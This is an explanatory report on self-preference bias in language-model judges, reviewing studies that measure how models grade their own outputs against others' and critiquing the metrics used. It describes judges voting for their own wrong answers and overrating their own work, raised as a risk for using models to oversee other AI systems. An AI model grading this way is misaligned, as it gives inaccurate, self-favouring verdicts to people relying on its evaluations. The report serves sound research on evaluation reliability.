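# Self-preference bias when language models grade or refine their own outputs

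## When a model judges its own work

Self-preference bias is the tendency of a large language model to favour its own writing when it grades texts. A large language model is a program, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, trained on a large amount of text to continue a piece of writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Since nearly any instruction can be the start of that writing, the same model can write an essay and then, in a new conversation, mark it out of ten. A language model that compares, scores or ranks texts is called a *judge*.

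People use language models as judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because the models do rather well. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the votes in which neither side declared a tie, while two human experts agreed with each other on 81%. But those figures cover answers by many models, so they don't measure how reliably GPT-4 judges its own.

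### One news story, four tasks

Suppose a local paper reports that a town council voted seven to four to close a bridge for six months of repairs, at a cost of £2 million. Model A's summary reads: "Councillors voted 7–4 to close the bridge for repairs." Model B's reads: "The bridge will shut for six months while the town spends £2 million on repairs." Model A now acts as judge. (The story and both models are fictitious.)

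In **pairwise comparison**, A sees the story and the two summaries, without being told who wrote them, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Judges often prefer the first text they see, so careful experimenters run each pair twice with the order swapped. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the same answer won both times. The method picks up small differences but requires many comparisons, since ten models make 45 pairs for every story.

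In **scoring with a rubric**, A reads one summary at a time and checks it against each criterion in a list. Here the criteria are whether the summary reports the decision, the cost and the length of the closure, and whether every statement is true to the story. A's own summary is accurate and reports the decision, but it leaves out the cost and the length of the closure. Many experiments use a looser version in which the judge gives one overall mark, say from 1 to 10. In both versions the work grows only with the number of texts, but a judge that sees one text at a time can miss a subtle difference between two good ones.

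In **self-refinement**, model A writes a summary, criticises it ("leaves out the cost"), rewrites it to address the criticism, and repeats the last two steps for a fixed number of rounds. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies a version in which a new draft replaces the old one only if A gives it a higher score, so the same model writes, criticises and judges the text. The usual alternative is *external feedback*, which is criticism or a score from a source other than the model that wrote the text.

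In **best-of-k selection**, A writes k summaries of the bridge story (eight, say), scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one without rewriting it. Developers can use the winners to train the model further, so a judge's errors can carry over to the next version. *Screening* works the same way but with a larger pool and several rounds. In each round, the judge discards the weakest remaining candidates. The pool may include the judge's own texts alongside texts by other authors.

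### What counts as self-preference

Suppose model A compares its summaries of a hundred news stories with model B's and picks its own 70 times. That 70% is A's *raw self-win rate*. It doesn't by itself show bias, because A may write better summaries than B.

Self-preference here means that a judge favours its own output more than quality explains and more than it favours a comparable text by another model. To measure this, an experimenter needs a *reference label*, a verdict treated as the true quality of each text. The label may come from a known correct answer, human raters, or a panel of outside models. Without both a good label and a good comparison, the experimenter can mistake three other things for self-preference.

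A model may prefer its own work because that work is better, which is called deserved preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which ten recent models each picked sets of ingredients for a story from a common pool. Every model then scored all the sets from 1 to 7 with the sources hidden. Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets 4.88 on average and the other models' sets 3.79, the widest gap of the ten. Nearly every other judge also put Kimi's sets among the best, so its preference may be deserved. Where a reference label shows which of two answers is better, a judge's votes for its own answer when it is the worse one are called *harmful self-preference*.

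Leniency can also lead a model to overrate its own work without favouring it, because a lenient judge overrates every text. In the same experiment, Mistral Large 3 gave its own sets 5.94 out of 7 and the other sets 6.02.

Models can also favour machine-written text in general over human-written text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as judges of news summaries. When comparing two summaries, all three models favoured their own most strongly if the other was written by a human. When scoring summaries one at a time, they mostly rated the human summaries below the machine ones, including those by other models. An experiment that compares a model's text only with human text therefore cannot show whether the model prefers its own writing or machine writing in general.

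A *control comparison* can separate self-preference from general leniency and from a preference for machine-written prose. It repeats the same judgement with another model's answer in place of the judge's own, to see whether the verdict changes. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on this method, comparing a judge's votes on itself with its votes on a different model. The substitute answer has to be of comparable quality, because otherwise the judge may favour its own answer for being better.

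Panickssery and colleagues use "self" to mean only that the same underlying model wrote the text and grades it, perhaps under quite different instructions. The word does not imply that the model has any notion of itself. They distinguish self-preference from *self-recognition*, a model's ability to tell its own text from other text. A judge could have either without the other. The bias may also extend to other models in the same *model family*, meaning models by one developer that share training data or methods. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4 favouring systems built on GPT-4 where human assessors see no real difference in quality.

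### Self-bias and self-preference

Some of the literature measures something else under a very similar name. Xu and colleagues, who report that the effect grows as a model keeps refining its text, define *self-bias* as the score that a model gives its own output minus the output's true score, averaged over n outputs:

self-bias = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − tᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the score one would expect the model to give its own output i, and tᵢ is the true score, ideally from human annotators. A positive result means that the model overrates its own work. The formula contains no text by anybody else. For scores, self-preference needs two more terms:

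self-preference = (own score − own true score) − (other's score − other's true score)

The average of the first bracket is self-bias. The second bracket is the judge's error on a comparable text by another model. Some invented marks out of ten for the bridge summaries show how the two quantities can differ.

| How judge A behaves | A's summary: true → given | B's summary: true → given | Self-bias | Self-preference |
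|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient to everyone | 6 → 8 | 6 → 8 | +2 | 0 |
| Accurate about itself, harsh on B | 6 → 6 | 6 → 4 | 0 | +2 |
| Generous to itself alone | 6 → 8 | 6 → 6 | +2 | +2 |
| Accurate, and the better writer | 8 → 8 | 6 → 6 | 0 | 0 |

The harsh judge would score zero on any test of self-bias, but it would still lower B's position in a league table. The accurate judge rates its own work two points higher than B's because its work is two points better.

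Whether self-bias or self-preference matters depends on the task. Self-refinement and ordinary best-of-k selection involve only the judge's own outputs, so self-bias is the natural thing to measure. However, a judge that adds two points to all eight of its samples still picks the same winner, so self-bias harms selection only when the judge overrates some samples more than others. Pairwise comparison and screening from a mixed pool compare the judge's text with text from other sources, so self-preference can change which texts are selected.

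The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Play Favorites* (2025) also uses "self-bias", but to mean that a judge scores its own outputs above equally good outputs from other models, which this report calls self-preference. A third term, "self-enhancement bias", is the oldest.

### The first reports

In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from research on social cognition. They tested for the bias with MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions they designed. Six chat models answered the questions, and then language-model judges and 58 human experts (mostly graduate students) compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it was the judge than when the humans were, and the win rate of Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, was 25% higher when it was the judge.

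That comparison improves on a raw self-win rate because the human votes stand in for true quality. Even so, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 favoured some other models as well as themselves, relative to the humans. Because they had little data and the differences were small, the authors wrote that their study "cannot determine" whether the bias exists. They also explained that a cleaner experiment is hard because it would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

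"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" suggests one way a model could favour its own answers without self-preference. It tested judges on 23 answers that contained a numbered list, padding each with a reworded copy of that list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. A judge that rewards length will favour its own answers when they are long, but it will also favour long answers from other models.

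Later papers have tended to drop the caveat. The 2023 work reported only a suspicion that language models prefer their own answers, along with two numbers. Xu and colleagues cite it as having pointed out this preference, and Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, cite it for a "documented" bias.

The other early report is more systematic, but its judges were of a different kind. Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, studied automatic metrics such as BARTScore, T5Score and GPTScore. Nobody asks these metrics for an opinion. The metric feeds a language model the news article and the finished summary, and reads off how probable the model finds the summary, token by token:

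score = Σ wₜ log p(hₜ | the earlier tokens, the article)

where hₜ is the summary's token at position t and wₜ is a weight, usually the same for every token. This is close kin to *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. (With every weight equal to one over the number of tokens, the score is exactly minus the logarithm of perplexity.) Low perplexity means familiar text, and familiar text scores high.

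Liu and colleagues had variants of six model families (BART, T5, GPT-2, GPT-3, FLAN-T5 and Cohere) summarise 500 articles from each of two collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM. Then 20 evaluators built on the same families scored the summaries. To remove differences in general leniency, they rescaled each evaluator's scores so that its least favoured writer got 0 and its most favoured got 1. Evaluators tended to give high scores to summaries from their own model family, especially when the writer and evaluator also matched in size and fine-tuning (further training on a particular collection). The pattern was much stronger when the evaluator worked from the article alone than when it also had a human-written reference summary.

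Some of the high scores on that diagonal have other explanations. Most BARTScore and GPTScore evaluators gave higher scores to longer summaries, and BART models without fine-tuning for summarisation wrote some of the longest. Sharing training data could also matter more than sharing a base model. T5 evaluators fine-tuned on XSUM preferred the summaries of a BART model fine-tuned on XSUM to those of plain T5. The study also barely controlled for summary quality. Panickssery and colleagues later remarked that the capability gap between its models made it hard to distinguish self-preference from a preference for better summaries.

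Liu and colleagues used two smaller collections of human-rated summaries to check whether the inflated scores simply reflected good writing. No evaluator closely matched the human ratings. The highest rank correlation on any measure was 0.55, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. But the collections had only about a hundred summaries per model and left out many of the models in the main experiment, so they drew no firm conclusion from this check. They also noted that they had tested only summarisation. They advised against grading a model's output with a metric built on the same model.

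There is a deeper reason to be cautious about applying this result to chatbots. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so if those probabilities are also the score, its own text is almost certain to score high. Whether a judge that reads a text and states a verdict has the same weakness is a separate empirical question. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* studied it by relating language models' evaluations to the perplexity of the texts they graded.

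The question matters more than it did in 2023 because models now grade benchmarks, supply the preferences used to train other models (both uses appear in *FairJudge* (2026)), and review the work of their own agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. Guey and Bougault's concern about agents is that if a model resists valid corrections to a draft because it wrote the draft, every self-review pipeline will work less well. They tested four mid-tier models for this resistance on short drafts with machine-checkable errors and did not detect it, though with 85 drafts they could not exclude an effect smaller than about 13 percentage points.

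## Comparing two answers: separating bias from deserved preference

How often a judge picks its own answer depends heavily on which model wrote the other answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B compare its own solutions with those of other models on the same 500 mathematics problems. It picked its own 86% of the time against Mistral-7B, a model about a tenth its size, and 16% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 86% may therefore just mean that the judge recognized the better solution, which was usually its own.

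### Splitting up the self-win rate

Suppose the experimenter has a reference label for every item, and so knows whether the judge's own answer was the better one. (Leave ties aside for now.) A judge can then go wrong in two ways. It can vote for its own answer when that answer is worse, which pushes its self-win rate above what it deserves. Or it can vote against its own answer when that answer is better, which pulls the rate down. The bias is what remains after subtracting one from the other:

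bias = (share of items where the own answer is worse × rate of voting for it there) − (share where it is better × rate of failing to vote for it there)

Suppose model A judges 100 pairs of answers, each containing one of its own and one by model B. A's answer is better in 60 of the pairs. A picks its own answer in 90% of those 60 and in 50% of the other 40.

| | A's answer is better (60 items) | A's answer is worse (40 items) |
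|---|---|---|
| A votes for its own answer | 54 | 20 |
| A votes for B's answer | 6 | 20 |

A's self-win rate is 74%. That includes 20 undeserved wins and leaves out 6 deserved ones, so the bias is 14 points.

Subtracting the deserved win rate from the actual one (74 − 60) also gives 14, and this works in general. If the judge's own answer is better on a share q of the items, and the judge votes for it at rate a when it is better and at rate h when it is worse, the self-win rate is qa + (1 − q)h. Subtracting q leaves (1 − q)h − q(1 − a), which is the formula above. An experimenter who wants only the net bias therefore needs only two win rates, the judge's and the reference's.

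But the net figure can hide errors that cancel out. If A had voted for itself on only 6 of the 40 items where its answer was worse, the bias would be zero even though A would still have got 12 verdicts wrong. The rate of harmful self-preference (50% in the table) is a different measure because it doesn't depend on how often the judge's answer is the worse one.

The formula also counts any surplus of votes for the judge's own answers as bias, whatever the cause. Suppose a judge picks every winner by coin flip, and its own answers are better on only 20% of items. It votes for itself half the time, so its measured bias is 30 percentage points (40 points of undeserved wins minus 10 points of missed ones), even though its verdicts don't depend on which answer is its own.

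### Tasks with checkable answers

The most reliable reference label is a known correct answer. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues used three datasets whose answers can be checked objectively: the 500 mathematics problems of MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions sampled from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and the Python programming tasks of MBPP+, where tests show whether the code works. Their eleven judges came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families and ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Earlier experiments had often given different judges different opponents, so the judges' self-win rates could not be compared.

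The judge saw the question and both answers without names. It replied with a single letter for one answer, the other, or a tie, without reasoning first. Letting it reason before the verdict lowers the harmful rates below. It judged each pair in both orders. If it chose a winner in one order and a tie in the other, the winner stood. If it chose a different winner in each order, the pair counted as a tie.

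For the main analysis the experimenters kept only the questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. On these they computed the share of a judge's votes for itself that were deserved (54 out of 74, or 73%, in the invented example) and the rate of harmful self-preference. Here are four of the eleven judges, with each percentage averaged over the seven opponents:

| Judge | Deserved share: maths | facts | code | Harmful rate: maths | facts | code |
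|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8 | 33.3 | 53.4 | 32.7 | 30.1 | 44.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 81.2 | 69.1 | 86.8 | 63.6 | 46.9 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6 | 88.8 | 81.0 | 34.3 | 73.4 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.3 | 84.1 | 85.1 | 86.2 | 73.5 | 62.7 |

Models that solved more problems picked their own answers more often, with a correlation of about 0.8 across the eleven judges on all three collections. The better solvers were also the better judges (correlations of 0.80 on mathematics, 0.71 on facts and 0.90 on code). The experimenters therefore conclude that much of the apparent self-preference in strong models is deserved.

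The results in the right half of the table look much worse. When Qwen2.5-72B got a mathematics problem wrong and its opponent got it right, it still voted for itself 86% of the time. This is compatible with 97% of its self-votes being deserved, because it seldom failed a problem that its opponent had solved. The experimenters interpret the pattern as overconfidence that grows with ability, and see a danger in using such models to oversee other AI systems.

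The 86% may be misleading because it is a plain average over seven opponents, and against five of them the harmful rate was exactly 100%. The published rates imply that there were only about three problems on which Qwen was wrong and Mistral-7B was right. Those three count as much in the average as all such problems against GPT-4o, where the rate was 53%. The harmful rate also doesn't rise smoothly with ability. On mathematics, Llama-3.3-70B had nearly the same harmful rate as the 3B Llama model, although it solved far more problems. The trend is clearer on factual questions and weak on code.

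The deserved shares also make the judge look better than it is, because they depend on the opponent. Against Mistral-7B, about 99% of Qwen's self-votes were deserved, but a judge that always voted for itself would also have reached about 99%, since Qwen's answer was nearly always the correct one. Against GPT-4o, only 45% of Qwen's self-votes on factual questions were deserved, and 40% on code. Most of the seven opponents are small models, so "mostly deserved" is a finding about strong judges facing mainly weak opponents, and it might not hold between equally strong models.

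The harmful rate also varies with the opponent, which is odd if it measures a model's favour for its own text. On factual questions that Qwen2.5-72B had answered wrongly, it chose its own answer every time against Llama-3.2-1B but 21% of the time against GPT-4o. The judge may be voting for whichever answer it rates as more convincing. A model is likely to rate its own mistake as convincing, and it might have voted for the same mistake in another model's answer. A known correct answer shows that a vote was wrong but not whether authorship influenced it, so Roytburg and colleagues add a control comparison.

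Another limit of checkable tasks is that they leave out style. The analysis drops questions where both answers are correct, which are the cases where a judge can only compare tone, layout and clarity. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to open-ended writing. They argue that the causes of self-preference lie in the model and not in the task, and that even a persuasive essay contains checkable facts. The second argument is reasonable for the facts in the essay, but it doesn't cover the rest.

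### Outside judges for open-ended tasks

If a user asks for an easy way to clean a showerhead, there is no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface* (a different Chen, Zhi-Yuan), let a panel of outside models stand in for one. Their measure, the DBG score, is the difference between the possibly biased judge and a "gold" judge:

DBG score = judge's self-win rate − panel's win rate for the same answers

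This is the net bias from the formula above, with the panel's majority verdict as the reference label. The panel was GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and the main judges came from other families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma). The experimenters drew 500 items each from AlpacaEval (general chatbot requests), WMT19 (German-to-English translation) and TruthfulQA (questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods). They capped most answers at 200 words to limit the effect of length. Each judge compared its own answer with another model's in both orders, and the answer with the higher average probability won.

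Four of the judges faced the same opponent, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, on the AlpacaEval requests:

| Judge | Picks itself (%) | Panel picks it (%) | DBG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 93.0 | 92.4 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.8 | 60.2 | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.8 | 49.0 | +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 52.3 | 54.5 | −2.2 |

On raw self-win rates QwQ-32B looks like the most biased judge by a wide margin, and it turns out to have almost no surplus at all. The last row is the example that Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues use to argue for a panel. When Llama judged the same pairs, it split them evenly, 50% each. Qwen therefore gave itself 2.3 points more than its rival gave it, which looks like a slight bias. But the panel gave Qwen more than either of them did. By that standard Qwen voted for itself a little too seldom, and Llama was the one with the surplus, of 4.5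 points. (These are small numbers. If judge and panel disagree on a quarter of 500 items, chance alone typically moves the gap by about two points.)

The mathematics behind the score shows when to trust it. The experimenters treat the judge's score for a text as the text's true quality plus a bias term b, which is zero for the other model's text. Let δ be the quality gap between the judge's own answer and the other one. A standard model of paired choices then gives the probability that the judge picks itself as σ(δ + b), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick that answer with probability σ(δ). The DBG score is the average difference:

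DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)] ≈ average of [σ′(δ) · b] for small b

The slope σ′(δ) is largest when the two answers are equally good, and it shrinks as the gap in quality widens. A bias of b = 0.5 raises a model's win rate by 12 points when the answers are equally good, but by less than 2 points when the model already deserves to win 95% of the time. QwQ-32B's score of 0.6 may therefore be low partly because its win rate could not rise much further. The panel already put that rate at 92.4%, so the score could not have exceeded 7.6.

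The model also has no term for plain error, so it attributes any departure from σ(δ) to b. This matters for the paper's best-known result, which concerns size.

### Do larger models favour themselves less?

Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues found less self-preference bias in larger models. When Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B judged each other's answers to the AlpacaEval requests, the larger model had a DBG score of 0.4 and the smaller one 21.6. They then tested Qwen2.5-Instruct models from 0.5B to 72B against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The 0.5B model scored 41.7 and the 14B model 2.1, and scores were much lower for models above 7B than for those at or below it. They recommend using larger models as judges and suggest that these may be better at following the instructions and assessing quality.

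If that is the reason, some of the small models' "bias" is only poor judgement. A judge that flipped a coin would also score 41.7 if the panel preferred its answers 8.3% of the time, which is plausible for a model compared with one 140 times its size. The paper also compares the pre-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has only learned to continue text, with the Instruct version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions. The pre-trained version scored 25.6 and the Instruct version 0.2, so the experimenters conclude that the further training doesn't make self-preference worse. But the published win rates imply that the panel preferred the pre-trained model's answers on about 18% of items, while the model itself preferred them on about 44%. Guessing would have produced a score of 32, so a score of 25.6 isn't evidence that the pre-trained model favours itself, though it may well do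 so.

The decomposition reconciles the two Chen papers, one of which finds that strong models are more prone to harmful self-preference and the other that large models have less bias. Suppose a weak model's answer is worse on 80% of items and it votes for itself on half of those. Its undeserved wins then make up 40% of all items. If a strong model's answer is worse on only 10% of items and it votes for itself on 90% of those, its undeserved wins make up only 9% of all items. The 9% matters to a user who wants an accurate league table, while the 90% matters to someone who relies on the judge to catch its own mistakes.

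### How good is the panel?

A DBG score is only as reliable as its panel of judges. In a later experiment, the same team used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite answers and so dropped it from the panel, leaving two outside judges instead of three. Before any rewriting, this panel gave Llama-3.1-70B a score of 3.3, up from 0.4, and Llama-3.1-8B a score of 18.7, down from 21.6. Both scores moved by 2.9 points in opposite directions, as expected if only the panel's verdict changed, because the two models share one reference and any increase in one model's deserved win rate lowers the other's by the same amount. If a panel prefers one model's style, that preference therefore raises the other model's measured bias.

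The team also checked the full panel against people. On 100 AlpacaEval requests, human annotators preferred the answer by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to the one by its 8B sibling 63% of the time, and the panel did so 66% of the time. But the panel and the annotators agreed on only 74 of the 100 items, when two raters voting at random at those rates would agree on about 54. Panel errors in opposite directions can cancel in the net score, but they still distort the harmful rate. For example, if a perfect judge's answer is better on 60 of 100 items and the panel mislabels 13 items in each direction, the judge's net bias is correctly measured as zero. However, the judge votes for its own answer on 13 of the 40 items where the panel calls that answer worse, so its harmful rate is measured as 33% when it should be zero.

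Picking the panel from other model families doesn't guarantee neutrality either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes evidence that judges favour models that function similarly to themselves, as well as models from their own family. Roytburg and colleagues reused the data from *Beyond the Surface* and found that its three outside judges largely agreed, but three models with the same preferences would also agree.

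Human raters are the obvious alternative, but their scores are noisy too. For *Play Favorites*, three trained raters scored each of 5,364 answers on several criteria. All three agreed 81% of the time, but mostly because nearly every answer got a high score. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged 0.28. The paper's main estimates barely changed when the experimenters replaced the human scores with those of outside models, which is somewhat reassuring. But even perfect human scores wouldn't separate a judge's self-preference from a preference for longer answers that people don't share.

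### Newer models and pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, use outside judges differently, to find pairs of answers of about equal quality. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored, from 0 to 10, the answers that 20 other models gave to 100 AlpacaEval requests. The experimenters treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. They then counted how often each model picked its own answer over an equal one in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it picked a given third-party answer over an equal third-party answer. The subtraction corrects for some judges being more decisive than others.

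Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured the others' answers, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a 560B-parameter model from Meituan, picked its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%, so a judge can also be biased against its own work.

Larger models did not reliably show less bias. Two versions of DeepSeek's 671B model scored +23 and +2 points, and Google's Gemma-3 models scored +18 at 12B and +15 at 27B. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, scored zero, but only because it hardly ever chose the same answer in both orders, so it was useless as a judge rather than fair. Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger models are often no less biased, and sometimes more so, which weakens the case for relying on a large judge to avoid the bias.

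The method's weak point is how it decides that two answers are equal in quality. The two outside judges differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the *same* answer, about twice the margin within which the method counts two different answers as equal. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers by perceived quality and agreed with the method's equal-or-unequal labels on 79.8% of pairs, in a sample deliberately chosen to include many close calls. So some of the "equal" pairs probably contained a better answer, and a model that usually wrote the better one would look biased when it correctly preferred its own.

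## Comparing two answers: allowing for an unsure judge

A model that can't solve a problem is usually a poor judge of solutions to it. This distorts the rate of harmful self-preference, which counts only the questions where the judge's own answer was the wrong one, and those tend to be questions it doesn't understand. A judge that guesses on them will pick its own wrong answer half the time, even if it doesn't favour itself.

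In the invented example above, model B's answer was better in 40 of the 100 pairs, and A still voted for its own answer in 20 of those 40. Suppose the experimenter repeats those 40 comparisons but replaces A's answers with answers from a third model, C, that are also worse than B's. If A votes for C's answers 18 times, it chooses another model's worse answers nearly as often as its own, so only about 2 of its 20 wrong votes suggest self-preference. If A votes for C's answers only 4 times, about 16 of the 20 suggest self-preference.

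### Substituting another model's losing answer

The control comparison of Roytburg and colleagues follows this idea in four steps.

1. Find the questions on which, by the reference label, the judge's answer lost to an answer by some opponent.
2. Show the judge its own answer and the opponent's, and record the probability that it assigns to a vote for its own. Do this in both orders and take the average.
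3. Find other models whose answers to the same question also lost to that opponent. Put each one in the place of the judge's answer, repeat step 2, and average the results.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first, and test whether the average difference is above zero.

If dᵢ is the difference on item i, N the number of items and s the standard deviation of the differences, then

excess = (1/N) Σ dᵢ

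t = excess / (s / √N)

A large t means chance alone would seldom produce so large an excess. Each difference compares two votes on the same question against the same opponent, so if a question confuses the judge, the effect should appear in both votes and largely cancel out. The test is one-sided, so it can detect a judge that favours its own answers but not one that is harder on them than on other models' answers.

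Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to 37,448 comparisons by reproducing four earlier experiments with 16 models. Two were those of the Chen papers. The others were the news summaries of Panickssery and colleagues and a reading-comprehension experiment by Mahbub and Feng. Here are some of the results, with the control rate worked out from the two published columns:

| Judge and task | Votes for own losing answer (%) | Votes for another model's losing answer (%) | Excess (points) | Items |
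|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, maths (MATH500) | 30.6 | 35.7 | −5.1 | 144 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths (MATH500) | 54.1 | 34.1 | +20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, facts (MMLU) | 62.0 | 42.7 | +19.3 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, facts (MMLU) | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, code (MBPP+) | 25.8 | 15.5 | +10.3 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, chat requests (AlpacaEval) | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 | 104 |

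Llama-3.2-3B voted for its own wrong solutions to mathematics problems 30.6% of the time, but it voted for other models' wrong solutions slightly more often, so the 30.6% does not show a bias toward its own work. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 42.7% of the time, so about a third of its votes for its own wrong answers go beyond what the control predicts.

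The control supports the suspicion that Qwen2.5-0.5B's high DBG score came from guessing. The model gave its own losing answers 49.8% and other models' losing answers 50.0%, so authorship had no visible effect on its votes. It may have been choosing at random or always picking the answer in the same position, since averaging over both orders makes the two look identical.

The control also helps explain why a judge's harmful rate depends on its opponent. In this reproduction, when the correct mathematics solution came from Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong solution 99.6% of the time and for other models' wrong solutions about 95% of the time. Something in Mistral's correct solutions led Qwen to reject them, whichever model wrote the alternative. Against GPT-4o, the harmful rate was only 40.6%, but the control rate was about 18%, so the control accounts for less than half of those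 votes. The Mistral comparison therefore provides much weaker evidence of self-preference than the GPT-4o comparison, despite its higher harmful rate, and it again rests on very few problems.

This changes which judges look risky. On code, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest harmful rates of the eleven judges but the highest excess. Someone choosing a judge by its harmful rate would have picked it over several models that favoured themselves less.

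### How much of the bias is left?

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that only 10.4% of self-preference exceeds the control, and that the judge's uncertainty accounts for the other 89.6%. According to their abstract on the conference website, however, 51% of earlier findings remain statistically significant and cover 89.6% of the total self-preference, which is nearly the opposite. The lay summary on the same page gives a third version, in which 89.6% of reported *instances* lack the signature of real self-preference. The paper's main table supports the first version, in which about 10% is left. It lists the percentage by which the control reduces each judge's rate, and those percentages average 89.6% when the four rows on news summaries are left out.

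The average percentage reduction is a poor measure of self-preference because a reduction can exceed 100%. Suppose one judge votes for its own losing answers 60% of the time and for other models' 30% of the time. Its excess is 30 points, so the control removes half of its apparent bias. A second judge has rates of 20% and 40%, so its excess is −20 points, a reduction of 200%. The average reduction is 125%, which suggests that there is no self-preference, although the first judge plainly favours itself. The average is similarly misleading for the factual questions, where it is about 93%, yet seven of the eleven judges have a statistically significant excess, and for three of them it is 17 points or more.

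The ratio also has a ceiling. The share of bad votes left after the control is

share left = (own rate − control rate) / own rate = 1 − control rate / own rate

The own rate can't exceed 100%, so the share left can't exceed one minus the control rate. Qwen2.5-72B's control rate on factual questions is 42.7%, so even if it voted for its own answer every time, only 57% of its "self-preference" would be left. Some of the drop to 10% is therefore built into the calculation, because the starting figure counts every vote for the judge's own losing answer as self-preference, including votes that any fallible judge would cast.

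The excess in points for each judge is more informative. In the main table, 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task keep a significant excess. Only 2 of 11 judges do on mathematics, where seven are at or below zero, compared with 7 of 11 on factual questions and 7 of 11 on code. Roytburg and colleagues had expected multiple-choice questions with fixed answers to behave like mathematics, and they suggest that the judges may respond to a persuasive style acquired in training. They don't dispute that self-preference exists, but they argue that earlier measurements attributed it to the wrong models.

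### Are the substitutes comparable?

The control only works if the substitute answers are about as convincing as the judge's own, and losing to the same opponent doesn't guarantee that. One wrong solution may have a small error in its last line while another makes no sense from the start. The strongest judge in a pool gets its substitutes from weaker models, whose mistakes are probably easier to spot, which would inflate its excess, while the weakest gets them from stronger models, which would push its excess below zero.

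The results roughly fit that pattern. On factual questions, the Qwen2.5 models' excess rises from 2.8 points at 3B to 19.3 at 72B, and the Llama models' excess ranges from −12.6 points for the 3B model to +23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. Either stronger models favour themselves more, as Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues feared, or they just face weaker substitutes.

Roytburg and colleagues reply that much stronger models fail on few of the same questions as the judge, so they supply few of its substitutes. They found that a judge's win rate was close to the average win rate of its substitutes, with a correlation of 0.85. They also tried two stricter ways of choosing substitutes.

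One check kept only substitutes that gave the *same* wrong answer as the judge. A judge that wrongly answers C will tend to vote for C whoever wrote it, which puts a substitute that wrongly answers D at a disadvantage. Averaged over mathematics, code and facts, the excess was still 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B, all more than three standard errors above zero. A shared mistake therefore can't fully explain the excess for these three models.

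The other was to use only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy, which addresses the worry about weak substitutes more directly. Now the same three judges had an excess of 2.1, 3.9 and 7.9 points, with standard errors between 3 and 4, and only the last is distinguishable from zero. The experimenters call the results consistent across all three methods. That seems generous. Qwen2.5-32B falls from 11.6 points with all substitutes to 3.9 with the closest two, and four of the eleven judges change sign under at least one of the stricter methods. (The averages in this check also don't match the main results. Gemma-2-27B is above zero on each of the three tasks in the main table and at −6.8 here.)

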